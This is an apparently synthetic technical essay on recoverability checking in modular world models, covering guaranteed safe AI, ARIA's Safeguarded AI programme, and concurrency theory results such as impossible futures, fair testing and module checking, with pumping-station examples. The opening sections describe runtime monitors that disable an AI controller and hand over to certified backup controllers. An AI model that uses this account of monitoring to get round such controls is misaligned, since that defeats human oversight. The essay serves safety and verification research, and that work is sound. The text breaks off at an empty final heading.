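# What modular world models must expose at their interfaces for recoverability checking

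## Modular world models and the recoverability question

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change, including in response to actions. Engineers use world models to predict how a power grid, an aircraft or a water network will behave, and sometimes to prove beforehand that a controller will keep it within limits. A modular world model consists of modules that each have their own internal state and affect one another only through their interfaces. A module's interface consists of the inputs and outputs that connect it to the rest of the model, together with whatever its builders have stated about them.

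A system is recoverable if it can always get back to a safe condition after leaving one. Checking this module by module is awkward, because a module that can recover on its own may fail to do so when its neighbours need to recover too. The contents of the interfaces determine how far a proof about the whole system can rest on separate proofs about its modules. Most of the relevant work comes from concurrency theory (the study of processes that run side by side), control theory and applied category theory. Recent proposals to prove AI systems safe relative to a world model have made the question more important in practice.

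### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped these proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and gave them a common structure. Each system has a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the model's terms; and a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The evidence may be a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation grows.

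Because every guarantee is relative to the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues place heavy demands on it. It must handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller cannot. For human behaviour, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check every one. The model should also cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, which means it may include behaviours the real system lacks but should not omit any the real system has. To keep the most detailed models tractable, Dalrymple and colleagues propose building them from approximate modules, as science treats a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms.

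Recovery becomes relevant at deployment, when a monitor would compare observations with the world model and disable the AI if the two disagreed. Disabling the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state once the main controller is off. In their self-driving example, the backup has a more restricted specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the operating environment. The backup is useful only if it can still reach a safe state when it takes over, and this must hold for every state in which the monitor might disable the AI.

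### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed-safe paper. Its original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to use that example to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

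Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected in 2024, so the agency cancelled the machine learning strand and moved its £18 million into modelling and verification tools. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient by making formal verification fast and cheap enough for critical software and infrastructure. World models remain central to the plan, with AI agents writing many of them under human audit. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Physical systems are to follow as the tools mature, and Ammann's examples include water and wastewater operations. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

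Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1), on theory, is the part of the programme most relevant to modularity. It is meant to define languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that takes little computation to check and whose existence implies the property in question. TA1.1 is to deliver a reference definition of these languages, consisting of their formal semantics, operators for composing models, a storable structure that supports version control, and a library of results about composability. Ammann wants the languages to handle continuous and infinite-dimensional state spaces as well as finite models, and to cover deterministic, random and nondeterministic dynamics.

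ARIA set out what composition should mean in the call for proposals that opened TA1.1, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The languages should allow three ways of combining models:

- Alternative modes with specified transitions between them. A pump, for instance, may be running, stopped or starting, and its physics differs in each mode.
- Systems that exist side by side and have to agree on a shared boundary. Models of two pumping stations on one water main must agree about the pressure where they meet.
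- Output that feeds input, so that the behaviour of one system determines the parameters of another. The voltage of a generator determines how much torque a pump motor can produce.

The modules may be of different kinds. For example, a differential equation for the water in a main may be connected to a Markov process (a model of random jumps between states) for a pump that sometimes fails. ARIA also wanted an incremental change to one component to propagate easily to the whole system and to require only incremental changes to the proof certificates.

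The 2024 call also included recovery in the design. For the machine-learning strand that it later cancelled, ARIA thought the most promising approach was to train "backup controllers". A backup controller would take over from an advanced AI and certifiably ensure safety from anywhere in a neighbourhood containing every state the AI could reach over a short time. Ammann still describes closed-loop applications as a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. Certifying such a design requires showing that safety is still attainable from each state in which the backup might take over. A modular system may have several backups, which must also work together.

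### What recoverability means

In a model with a starting state and transitions between states, a state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the start. The safe set consists of the states the system must be able to return to. For a single pumping station, it might contain the states in which the pump is running.

The weaker form of recoverability, possible return, requires that from every reachable state, some continuation leads back to the safe set. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time, the formula for this is AG EF(safe). A means "on all paths", G (globally) means "at every moment", E means "there exists a path", and F (finally) means "now or at some later moment". A system that returns to the safe set and leaves it again is still in a reachable state, so it can return once more.

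Possible return does not distinguish between what a controller chooses and what merely happens. Suppose a stopped pump will restart only if the mains voltage recovers by itself. A continuation that leads to safety exists, so the station satisfies AG EF(safe), even though its operator cannot cause the restart. Enforceable return excludes such cases by requiring that, from every reachable state, the controller has a single strategy that reaches the safe set under every sequence of disturbances. A disturbance is an input or uncertain outcome that the controller does not choose, and a strategy is a rule that picks the next control action from what has happened so far.

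Three other properties are easy to confuse with these two. The table sets out all five for the single station.

| Property | Formula | What it means for the station |
|---|---|---|
| Staying safe | AG(safe) | The pump never stops. |
| Return on every run | AG AF(safe) | After any stop the pump restarts sooner or later, whatever the operator does. |
| Enforceable return | needs a logic of strategies | After any stop the operator can bring about a restart, whatever the disturbances. |
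| Possible return | AG EF(safe) | After any stop, some course of events ends in a restart. |
| Exact undoing | a return to the very same state | After the restart, fuel and wear are also as they were before the stop. |

If every state has at least one successor, each of the first four rows implies the next, but none implies the one before it. For example, a station whose operator may leave it switched off for good has enforceable return but does not return on every run. Exact undoing is a separate property, since a restarted pump is back in the safe set even though it has burnt fuel and worn its bearings.

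Over-approximation, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend and ARIA gives as an aim of TA1.1, can show that a system stays safe but not that it can return. An over-approximate model includes all the real system's behaviours and some that the real system lacks. If none of the model's behaviours leaves the safe set, the real system stays safe too. But the model's only way to return may be a behaviour that the real system lacks, in which case the model is recoverable and the real system is not. A module description that is conservative for checking safety can therefore be over-optimistic for checking recoverability.

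### Points of no return and deadlines

A system lacks possible return exactly when it can reach a point of no return, a state from which it can never reach the safe set. The literature on timed systems has a closely related definition that starts from states to avoid. In *On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems*, Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2021) studied drones that must keep photographs of certain places up to date and fly back to a base to recharge. They label some configurations critical, such as those with an empty battery or an outdated photograph. A point of no return is a configuration that is not itself critical but from which every infinite run eventually reaches a critical one. A system is recoverable if it has at least one infinite run free of critical configurations and no run that has avoided them so far can reach a point of no return.

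In their model, each move uses one unit of a drone's energy. In still air, a drone ten moves from base with ten units left has not yet failed, but it can no longer get home with any charge in its battery. The two definitions agree in cases like this one, where a system that cannot get home must eventually fail. They differ for a system that can stay outside the safe set indefinitely without harm. Such a system never becomes critical, so Kanovich and colleagues would not place it past a point of no return, even if it can never reach the safe set again.

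Kanovich and colleagues also explain why such properties don't fit the usual classification into safety ("nothing bad ever happens") and liveness ("something good eventually happens"). The definitions of these properties alternate between "for all" and "there exists", as AG EF does. A single run can refute the claim that a system stays safe, but not the claim that it can return, because the second claim depends on the alternatives open at each point along the run.

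Neither definition limits how long a return may take, and for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing a return at some unspecified time is worthless. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, supplied a version with a deadline. In the architecture they study, a decision module assesses the level of risk at regular ticks and hands control from an unverified main controller to a trusted safe controller when the risk rises. Their examples use four levels, from worst to best: bad, unsafe, safe and safer. Suppose the safe controller takes over at the level "safe" and hands back at "safer". The system is recoverable within t ticks if two conditions hold on every run that starts at "safe" or better:

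- The system never passes through a bad state, even between two ticks.
- Whenever it is at the level "safe", it is at "safer" or better t ticks later.

The definition covers every run because the system already includes the safe controller, whose strategy is fixed, so runs differ only in what the controller does not decide. Nigam and Talcott proved that, if the ticks are close enough together, checking a single recovery period of t ticks is enough, instead of checking runs of unlimited length.

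The experiments show how much recoverability depends on assumptions about the surroundings. In one scenario, a car follows another on a motorway, with a tick every 0.1 seconds. When the car in front could brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, the follower failed to recover within two, three or four ticks. With a very aggressive safe controller, it recovered within two. When the car in front braked at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the follower recovered within two ticks without the more aggressive controller. The result for harder braking covers only one recovery period, because the check that the ticks were close enough together did not finish within the hour allowed. If each car is a module, the braking limit of the car in front must appear at the interface, because the follower's recovery depends on it.

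### Why check module by module

For a finite model, a simple procedure decides whether return to a safe state is possible. It marks the safe states, then repeatedly marks every state that has a transition into a marked state, until it finds no new ones. The system is recoverable if every reachable state is marked. The work grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions. If each of n modules has k states, their combination has up to k^n joint states, a growth that computer scientists call state explosion. Twenty modules with ten states each have 200 states between them but up to 10^20 joint states. A computer that processed a billion states per second would need about three thousand years to visit them all.

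Clever encodings help without removing the problem. Kanovich and colleagues, whose clocks run for ever, reduce an infinite set of configurations to a finite one by recording the time differences between facts in place of absolute times. A fact in their model is one item of information, such as a drone's position and charge. With m facts of size at most s, the number of distinct configurations is at most

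(D + 2)^(m−1) · J^m · (E + 2ms)^(ms),

where D is the largest number in the specification, J counts the kinds of fact, and E counts the constants and function symbols. The number of facts appears in every exponent, and each additional drone adds a fact. For the class of systems they consider, in which only finitely many actions fit into a bounded time, deciding recoverability is PSPACE-complete. This means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

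ARIA's plans contain further reasons to work module by module. Many of the intended models are continuous, so they have no finite k and exhaustive marking is impossible. A certificate for one huge joint model would also be hard to keep up to date under the requirement that small changes have small consequences, because replacing a single pump alters the joint model everywhere. Ammann also wants a regulator to be able to accept a vendor's safety case, and one team to be able to build on a component that another has verified, sometimes without seeing sensitive details. The people who combine the modules may then have only the interfaces to work with.

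### Two pumping stations that share a generator and a main

A small example shows what can go wrong. Two pumping stations, A and B, supply the same town and share one generator and one water main. A pump may stop at any time, and the safe set is the set of states in which both pumps are running. Starting a pump takes much more power than running it, so the generator can support only one start at a time. A start also sends a pressure surge through the main, so only one pump may start into it at a time. Before a restart, each station's control software therefore reserves both the generator and the main, and it keeps each reservation until the pump is running. Station A's software reserves the generator first, while station B's reserves the main first.

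Either station can always restart while the other is running, because nothing blocks its two reservations. If both stop, and A reserves the generator while B reserves the main, each waits for what the other holds and neither ever restarts.

The example is small enough to check in full. Each station has four states: running, stopped, waiting with one reservation, and starting with both. That makes sixteen combinations, three of which are impossible because both stations would hold the same reservation. The system can return to both pumps running from twelve of the remaining thirteen. The thirteenth, the standoff, is a point of no return, and the system can reach it from normal operation in four steps (two stops and two reservations).

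Suppose each station's interface contains two statements: that the station needs the generator and the main to restart, and that it will restart once it has both. Both statements are true, and they would still be true if station B reserved the generator first, as A does, which would prevent the standoff. The same interfaces therefore fit both a system that can always recover and one that can get stuck forever, so we cannot prove from these interfaces alone which kind of system we have. They must also include some information about the order of reservations or about what a station does while it waits. The interface question for recoverability is what interfaces must contain for such a proof to be possible.

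### Whether ARIA has asked the question

The ARIA documents discussed here imply this question but do not state it explicitly. The technical requirements in the 2024 call come close. They include composition across specified boundaries and certificates that survive local changes. A certificate can survive a change inside one module only if the rest of the proof relied on nothing about that module beyond its interface. The call does not specify what the interface would need to contain for any particular property. ARIA wanted certificates to support universally quantified combinations of linear inequalities between the probabilities of conditions at different times. It is not obvious that statements of this form can express the nested "for every state there is some continuation" that possible return requires. ARIA said the language "may" support a richer probabilistic temporal logic.

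*Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) summarises a workshop that ARIA held in Birmingham a month before the call. One group discussed a theory in which interfaces and the maps between them form one axis and systems form the other. It also discussed possible links to rely/guarantee reasoning, which proves each part correct under stated assumptions about the others. Another group discussed compositional specifications "beyond reachability". Reachability, meaning whether a system can get from one state to another, is the EF half of possible return. The summary does not discuss possible return as a whole.

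Dalrymple and colleagues touch on interfaces when they discuss the verifier in the guaranteed-safe paper. They note that many AI components have no formal specification of their own, and point to techniques that infer a decomposition of a system and the contracts between its parts. Each contract pairs an assumption about inputs with a guarantee about outputs. They offer these techniques as a way to make verification scale, and don't treat recovery separately. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann promises composability results and certified backup controllers, but doesn't address what the composability results would have to provide for the controllers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 projects under TA1.1. Several concern the composition of systems or certificates for temporal logic, but none has recovery in its title.

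## What an interface must carry when modules have discrete states

Concurrency theory has a nearly exact answer for modules with discrete states. In *Liveness, Fairness and Impossible Futures*, Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve (2006) studied requirements of the form "after this history, at least one of these continuations is still possible". Possible return is one such requirement. They worked out what a description of a module must record for such requirements to carry over to any larger system that contains the module, and found that a list of the module's traces is not enough.

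### Transition systems and interchangeable modules

A labelled transition system models a module as a set of states and transitions between them, each labelled with the name of an action. The visible actions form the interface. A silent action, written τ, stands for any internal step that the module's surroundings can neither observe nor influence. A trace is a sequence of visible actions that the module can perform, leaving out any silent steps.

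Parallel composition joins modules into one system. In the examples below, modules that share an action perform it together, and only when all of them are ready, while each module performs its private and silent actions alone. Once no other module needs a shared action, a designer can hide it, which makes it silent. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve use the operators of the process calculus CCS, which differ in detail from those above, but they note that the composition and hiding operators of another calculus, CSP, would also have worked for the classification below.

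If an interface is to stand in for a module, two modules with the same interface must be interchangeable. An equivalence between modules is a congruence if swapping a module for an equivalent one always gives an equivalent system, whatever the surroundings. Van Glabbeek (2010), in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, described the least demanding equivalence for a given purpose. One first chooses the properties that matter and the permitted ways of combining modules. Modules p and q are then equivalent when, for all surroundings C and every chosen property φ,

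C[p] has φ if and only if C[q] has φ.

An interface must distinguish any two modules that are not equivalent in this sense, because some surroundings would work with one and fail with the other. It may treat equivalent modules as the same.

### A phone and a pump that may never recover

Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve begin with a mobile phone that can redial a number until it gets through. In the manual's diagram, each attempt either connects or fails, and after a failure the owner can try again. The phone as built has a bug that can corrupt its data during redialling, after which every attempt fails. When the owner complains, the firm that certified the phone replies that the phone is equivalent to the diagram under "ready simulation", a standard way of comparing processes. The firm is correct, but ready simulation does not preserve the property the owner wanted, that every attempt has a chance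 of success.

A pumping station can have the same fault. Station P has two states, running and stopped. The action *stop* takes it from running to stopped, and *restart* takes it back. Station Q has the same two states and actions, but once stopped it may take a silent step into a third state, seized, where it can do nothing. The traces of both stations start with *stop*, alternate between *stop* and *restart*, and can have any length. An interface that lists only traces is therefore identical for P and Q.

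Each station is now connected to a town's supply network, which is supplying until the station stops and then interrupted until the station restarts. The safe set contains the joint states in which the network is supplying. With P, the joint system has two reachable states and can always return to the safe set. With Q, it has a third, in which the station has seized and can never restart, so the network stays interrupted. This third state is a point of no return that cannot be detected from the list of traces.

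### Impossible futures

The missing information concerns what may have become unavailable after each trace. An impossible future of a module p is a pair (σ, G), where σ is a trace and G is a set of continuations. In symbols, the set of impossible futures is

I(p) = { (σ, G) : for some state p′, p can reach p′ by performing σ, and p′ can perform no sequence in G }.

The pair (*stop*, {*restart*}) is an impossible future of Q, because Q may have seized after stopping. It is not one of P.

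Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve write AGEF(σ, G) for the requirement that, in every state the module can reach by performing σ, it can still perform at least one sequence in G. This is the negation of the definition above, so p satisfies AGEF(σ, G) if and only if (σ, G) is not in I(p). Two modules therefore have the same AG EF properties exactly when they have the same impossible futures.

These properties refer to visible actions, whereas a safe set contains states. A module can link the two with a visible "all clear" action that is available in all of its safe states and no others, and that leaves the state unchanged. Possible return then requires that "all clear" can still occur after every trace, perhaps after other actions. Without this action or a similar signal that shows whether the module is safe, an interface cannot support a proof of return.

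Impossible futures also provide a way to combine two interfaces. Suppose a module and its surroundings share all their visible actions and have performed the trace σ together. Let M be the set of action sequences by which the surroundings could still bring the whole system to safety from their current state. The system can return if the module can perform at least one sequence in M, so it has a point of no return exactly when some such pair (σ, M) is an impossible future of the module.

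The standoff between the two pumping stations that share a generator and a main fits this pattern. Station A keeps the generator until its pump is running, so after *stop* and *reserve generator* it cannot perform any continuation that begins with *release generator*. Once station B has reserved the main and is waiting for the generator, only those continuations could end the standoff. If A's interface lists this impossible future, anyone combining the two interfaces can find the standoff. If A's software released the generator after a timeout, A would no longer have this impossible future.

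The definition also implies that an interface for recoverability can safely overstate, but not understate, what a module may become unable to do. Listing an impossible future that the module lacks may cause a false alarm, but it cannot make an unrecoverable system look recoverable. Omitting an impossible future that the module has can do so, and over-approximation causes such omissions. For example, adding a restart from Q's seized state removes (*stop*, {*restart*}) from the list.

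### Four levels of preservation

One might hope for a compromise, an interface somewhat richer than traces that preserves a few important recovery properties. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve proved that very few compromises exist. A congruence for parallel composition falls into one of four classes:

| AG EF properties that the congruence preserves | Example |
|---|---|
| All of them | Weak bisimilarity, under which each module can match the other's visible moves step by step |
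| The testable ones only | Fair testing equivalence |
| The safety properties only | Trace equivalence |
| None, apart from trivial ones | Failures equivalence, in a version that does not record which traces are absent after a possible endless run of silent steps |

A safety property is written here as an AG EF property with an empty set of continuations, since AGEF(σ, ∅) means that σ never happens. A property is trivial if it holds for every module or for none. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve call an AG EF property proper if it is neither a safety property nor trivial, and the proper properties are the ones that concern recovery.

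Trace equivalence preserves no proper property, and we can use the two stations to show why. For any proper property AGEF(σ, G) and a sequence ρ in G, we can build a relay that performs σ, waits for a station to restart, and then performs ρ. If we connect the relay to station P, which has already stopped, and hide the station's own actions, the combined system has the property, because P can always restart and let the relay continue. With Q in place of P, the property fails, because Q may seize before the relay gets its signal. Since P and Q have the same traces, no interface that records only traces can distinguish the two combined systems.

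The general proof uses the same idea. If a congruence equates two modules that differ in even one impossible future, suitable surroundings can turn that difference into a failure of any untestable AG EF property. Similarly, a congruence that fails to preserve one testable property preserves no proper AG EF property.

Traces are sufficient for a deterministic module, which has no silent steps and never has two transitions with the same action leading from one state to different states. After a given trace, such a module can be in only one state, so the longer traces that begin with that trace show everything it can still do. The control software of stations A and B is deterministic, so the permitted sequences of reservations and releases would be enough, provided that the interface also states that the module is deterministic. Of P and Q, only P could truthfully be declared deterministic.

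### Fair testing

The less demanding of the two equivalences that preserve proper AG EF properties comes from a theory of testing. A test is another module with a special action that signals success. *Fair Testing* (Rensink and Vogler, 2005) uses a version called should-testing, in which a module passes a test if every finite run of the two together has either reached success or can be extended to reach it. Two modules are equivalent if they pass the same tests. Passing a test is a kind of possible return, with the test as the module's surroundings.

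Older testing theories are less suitable. The best known, must-testing, treats an endless loop of silent steps as catastrophic, which rules out systems that retry after a failure. Another, acceptance testing, is not a congruence. Rensink and Vogler illustrate this with two controllers that should offer a choice between options B and C. The correct one switches between them on a timeout, while the faulty one picks one at the start and keeps it. Acceptance testing treats the two controllers as equivalent while the timeouts are visible, but once the timeouts are hidden, only the correct controller can always still provide either option.

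Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve showed that an AG EF property is testable if it is trivial or if, for every sequence in G with more than one action, G also contains the first action as a sequence by itself. In effect, the property must be that some action from a given set can come next. "After a stop, a restart is possible" has this form, so fair testing distinguishes P from Q. "After a failed call, the phone can try again and connect" does not have this form, because trying alone does not count as connecting.

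Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve show what fair testing misses with a variant of the faulty phone in which frantic redialling can sometimes repair the corrupted data. This phone is equivalent to the manual's diagram under fair testing, even though it can still reach a state in which the next attempt is bound to fail. Fair testing can't detect this difference in any surroundings. Surroundings that allow only one more attempt can get stuck with either phone, since a sound phone may also fail to connect. If attempts are unlimited, a connection always remains possible with either phone.

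Which equivalence an interface needs therefore depends on the requirement. We can test whether the whole system can return to its safe set by hiding every action except "all clear" and requiring that "all clear" can always come next. Fair testing preserves this requirement in all surroundings, and by the four-level classification no coarser congruence does. If the specification also says that every restart attempt must have a chance of success, fair testing is too coarse and the interface must record the impossible futures in full.

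There is a technical reason to prefer impossible futures even when fair testing would do. Engineers often describe a repeating module by an equation, such as

X = *try*·X + *try*·*run*,

which says that each try either leaves the module as it was or allows it to run. They then verify a design by showing that it satisfies the equation, and this works only if all solutions are equivalent. Under fair testing they are not. One solution can always still run. Another may, on its first try, enter an endless series of tries that never leads to running. Fair testing accepts both, because it does not record at which try the module became trapped. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve showed that impossible futures, with one extra bit about initial silent steps, give the coarsest congruence that both detects deadlock and makes such solutions unique. Their proof covers only equivalences coarser than a strict form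 of weak bisimilarity, a condition that excludes no known candidate.

Either kind of interface can also support the stronger claim that a system returns on every run, under a fairness assumption. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve assume that a run eventually reaches any set of states that stays reachable throughout. Under this assumption, "after σ, one of the sequences in G will happen" is equivalent to a collection of AG EF properties, one for each partial step towards G. For example, the claim that after *a* either *b* or the sequence *c*, *d* will follow requires that one of the two be possible after *a*, and that *d* be possible after *a* and *c*. Fair testing preserves every such collection. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve recommend verifying the AG EF properties directly, since these need no fairness assumption.

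### Interfaces for a single property

Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering that treats machines as automata, arrived at nearly the same equivalence while working on practical problems. It calls a system nonblocking if the system has possible return when the safe set is the states in which its task is complete. Ware and Malik (2011), in *A State-Based Characterisation of the Conflict Preorder*, say that two modules conflict if their combination can block. Modules can conflict even if each is nonblocking alone, as stations A and B do. Modules that block alone can also form a nonblocking combination.

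Conflict equivalence treats two modules as the same if they conflict with exactly the same surroundings. It is the coarsest congruence that preserves the nonblocking property, so it is an exact interface for that single property. In Ware and Malik's account, each reachable state of a module requires the surroundings to allow at least one of the sequences by which the module can finish from that state. A replacement module is acceptable if it adds no requirements beyond those the original imposed, explicitly or implicitly. Conflict equivalence differs from fair testing on modules that may already block by themselves, which it can simplify further.

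The simplification relies on what Ware and Malik call certain conflicts, which are traces that the surroundings must never allow because allowing them always makes blocking possible. Suppose that a module can finish after *a* only through *b*, which may also lead to a deadlock. The trace *a*, *b* is then a certain conflict. So is *a* by itself, since surroundings that allow *a* must also allow *b* if the module is ever to finish. Everything after a certain conflict can be merged into a single dead state.

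The traces that remain describe the most general behaviour of any surroundings that are compatible with the module. They are close to what the verification literature calls a weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the surroundings under which the module satisfies a chosen property. A weakest assumption is useful because it can leave out everything about the module that is irrelevant to that property. For a safety property, the assumption can be a set of permitted traces, and any surroundings that keep to it are acceptable. For recoverability, the assumption must state what the surroundings have to keep offering as well as what they must avoid. A nonblocking module, for example, has no certain conflicts and so permits every trace, but surroundings that do not take part in a restart will still trap it.

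### The size and cost of exact interfaces

A module usually has infinitely many impossible futures, so a usable interface needs a finite representation of them. For each state of a finite module, Rensink and Vogler, who call impossible futures "tree failures", construct an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences the module cannot perform from that state. To check that a new module has no impossible future that the old one lacked, their algorithm runs the new module while tracking all the states the old one could be in after the same trace. At each point, at least one of those old states must rule out every sequence that the new module's current state rules out.

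Fair testing takes more work to check, because a loss that has already occurred in one module may correspond to a loss that occurs only later in the other. Rensink and Vogler proved that the comparison is still decidable for finite modules. A direct version of their algorithm could take doubly exponential time. They refined it so that, for a fixed set of actions, the time is at most exponential, with an exponent proportional to the numbers of states. For modules with m and n states, Ware and Malik quote the bound as

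m · n · 2^(3m+5n),

and give one for their own method, with k visible actions, of

k · n² · 2^(2m+2n).

For two modules with ten states and four actions, the older method would need about 10^26 steps in the worst case and the newer one about 4 × 10^14, ignoring constant factors. Both figures are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so the problem itself may be easier. The exponents depend on the sizes of the two descriptions being compared, not the size of the whole system, so adding a twenty-first module adds one more comparison rather than multiplying the number of steps. The interfaces must still be combined afterwards, and their combination can grow just as the full model would.

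In the worst case, an exact interface is no smaller than the module it describes. Rensink and Vogler proved that any module that can replace a deterministic one under fair testing must match it step by step. So if no two states of the deterministic module behave alike, every exact description of it has at least as many states as the module. An exact interface for such a module also reveals all of its externally relevant behaviour, which is awkward if a vendor wants to keep the design private.

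Compositional methods keep models small mainly by hiding actions. *A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control* (Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to simplify each module, join two of them, hide the actions that no other module uses, simplify the result and repeat. Hidden actions become silent steps, which often allow states to merge. The procedure works best when modules are loosely connected, because many actions then soon become private. When part of a system changes, the results for the unchanged parts remain valid, as ARIA wanted for its certificates.

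Rensink and Vogler carried out such a reduction for a version of the alternating bit protocol, which delivers messages over channels that may lose them. The sender attaches a bit to each message and may repeat the message until an acknowledgement with the same bit arrives. They joined the sender to the message channel, hid the actions between the two, and merged states that had become equivalent. They did the same for the receiver and the acknowledgement channel. The two halves together were equivalent to a simple buffer that accepts one message and then delivers it, even though the channels can lose any number of messages. Observation congruence, a stricter equivalence based on weak bisimilarity, would have kept some of the merged states separate, so using a coarser equivalence made the intermediate descriptions smaller.

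The approach also works on larger models. According to Malik and colleagues, programs that store each joint state separately have handled 100 million states on ordinary computers, and symbolic methods, which store whole sets of states compactly, have handled 10^20 or more. Simplifying the modules first makes it possible to check even larger models. *Compositional Verification in Supervisory Control* (Flordal and Malik, 2009) used simplifications based on fair testing to check the nonblocking property on industrial-scale models.

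A certificate for a replacement module only has to compare it with the old one in one direction. An upgraded pump may have fewer impossible futures than the old pump, but no new ones. *On the Axiomatizability of Impossible Futures* (Chen, Fokkink and van Glabbeek, 2015) gives a finite set of algebraic laws that is enough to derive every valid one-way comparison between modules without loops. Its ordering also requires the two modules to have the same traces and adds a condition on initial silent steps. No finite set of laws is enough to derive every valid equivalence, so a proof that two modules are fully interchangeable generally has to establish each direction separately. Most modules of interest have loops, including every pump that can restart more than once, and these need the automata-based methods or additional rules for recursion.

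### How far the answer reaches

These results hold for systems with discrete actions, and the decision procedures require finitely many states. Modules with unbounded counters, such as many Petri nets, need other methods. An interface that must work in all surroundings is also larger than some projects need. If the neighbouring modules are already known, the interface has to distinguish only the modules that those neighbours would distinguish.

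Van Glabbeek states that the theory's transition systems also leave out time and probability, so they cannot be used to compare modules by speed. A station that takes a year to restart has the same impossible futures as one that takes a minute, and a restart with a one-in-a-million chance counts the same as a certain one. The transitions also don't show who or what causes them, so the results concern whether return is possible, not whether it can be enforced.

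## Separating available choices from outside disturbances

To prove that return is enforceable, we have to know who or what decides each transition. Suppose a valve in the town's water main can be closed, moving, open or jammed. A command sets the closed valve moving, and the valve then either opens or jams. The crew can release a jammed valve, which leaves it closed. An open valve may slip shut. The safe set contains only the open state.

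Return is possible from every state, because the crew can release a jammed valve and the valve can then open on the operator's command. Whether return is enforceable depends on what determines whether the valve opens or jams. Suppose the operator sets the speed of the stroke, and a slow stroke always opens the valve while a fast one always jams it. The operator can then enforce return by choosing the slow stroke. Now suppose the outcome depends on grit in the valve instead. The operator can repeat the command forever, but no strategy rules out the possibility that the valve jams every time, however unlikely that is. Both valves have the same states, transitions and impossible futures, so the interface must also mark whether the controller or a disturbance determines each outcome.

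### Checking a module in every environment

Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking* (1996) illustrates the same ambiguity with two drinks machines. Both boil water and then serve tea or coffee, but the first chooses the drink itself and the second lets the customer choose. The machines have identical trees of possible executions, so AG EF(tea) holds for both under ordinary model checking, which tests a temporal formula against a model. But the second machine never serves tea if every customer asks for coffee.

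Module checking removes the ambiguity by dividing a module's states into system states and environment states. All successors of a system state remain available, but the environment may block any successors of an environment state as long as it leaves at least one. The blocked successors can change between visits, so a single environment state with two successors allows infinitely many environments. The module passes only if the formula holds in all of them.

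Whether the environment can withhold actions makes no difference to properties that concern every run, such as AG(safe) and AG AF(safe). Withholding an action only removes runs, so these properties are hardest to satisfy when the environment withholds nothing. It does matter for AG EF(safe), because withholding an action can remove the only way back to a safe state.

Checking therefore becomes harder. AG EF belongs to CTL, a branching-time logic for which ordinary checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi proved that module checking for CTL is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. It is as hard as deciding whether a formula has any model, because the environment's choices can encode any labelling of a tree.

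AG EF by itself escapes this cost. Kupferman and Vardi check it in linear time by changing one rule in the backward marking procedure for possible return. The new procedure marks the safe states, then any system state with at least one marked successor, and any environment state whose successors are all marked, until it finds no more. If the system states are the controller's and the environment states belong to disturbances, the marked set is

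μY. safe ∨ (c ∧ EX Y) ∨ (d ∧ AX Y),

where μY denotes the smallest set Y that the rules generate, c and d hold where the controller and the disturbances decide, EX means "in some successor" and AX "in every successor". From each state in this set, the controller can enforce return by always moving to a state that the procedure marked earlier. Return is enforceable if the set contains every reachable state.

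For the valve with an adjustable stroke, the controller chooses which state follows the moving state, so the marks spread from open to moving, closed and jammed. For the valve with grit, disturbances determine which state follows the moving state. One possible successor, jammed, is unmarked, so the procedure stops at once with only the open state marked.

Module checking may also need more memory than ordinary checking. For a system composed of many modules, ordinary checking of AG EF needs memory only polynomial in the sizes of the modules, because it can search the joint states without storing them all, even though their number grows exponentially. Module checking of AG EF is PTIME-complete, so a method that uses comparably little memory exists only if every problem solvable in polynomial time has one.

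The procedure also assumes that the environment never blocks the system. If the valve could stay in the moving state forever, it would be a mistake to mark that state just because both of its listed outcomes are safe. An interface must therefore guarantee that one of the listed outcomes will occur, or list "nothing happens" as an outcome.

The module's boundary also doesn't separate choices from disturbances, since the grit is inside the valve and the operator's command comes from outside. If we labelled the moving state a system state because the valve itself determines the outcome, module checking would count "open" as available and pass the valve, just as it passes the first drinks machine. Labelling actions as inputs, outputs and internal steps is therefore not enough, because the controller may decide some inputs and disturbances may decide some internal steps.

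### When over-approximation invents a way back

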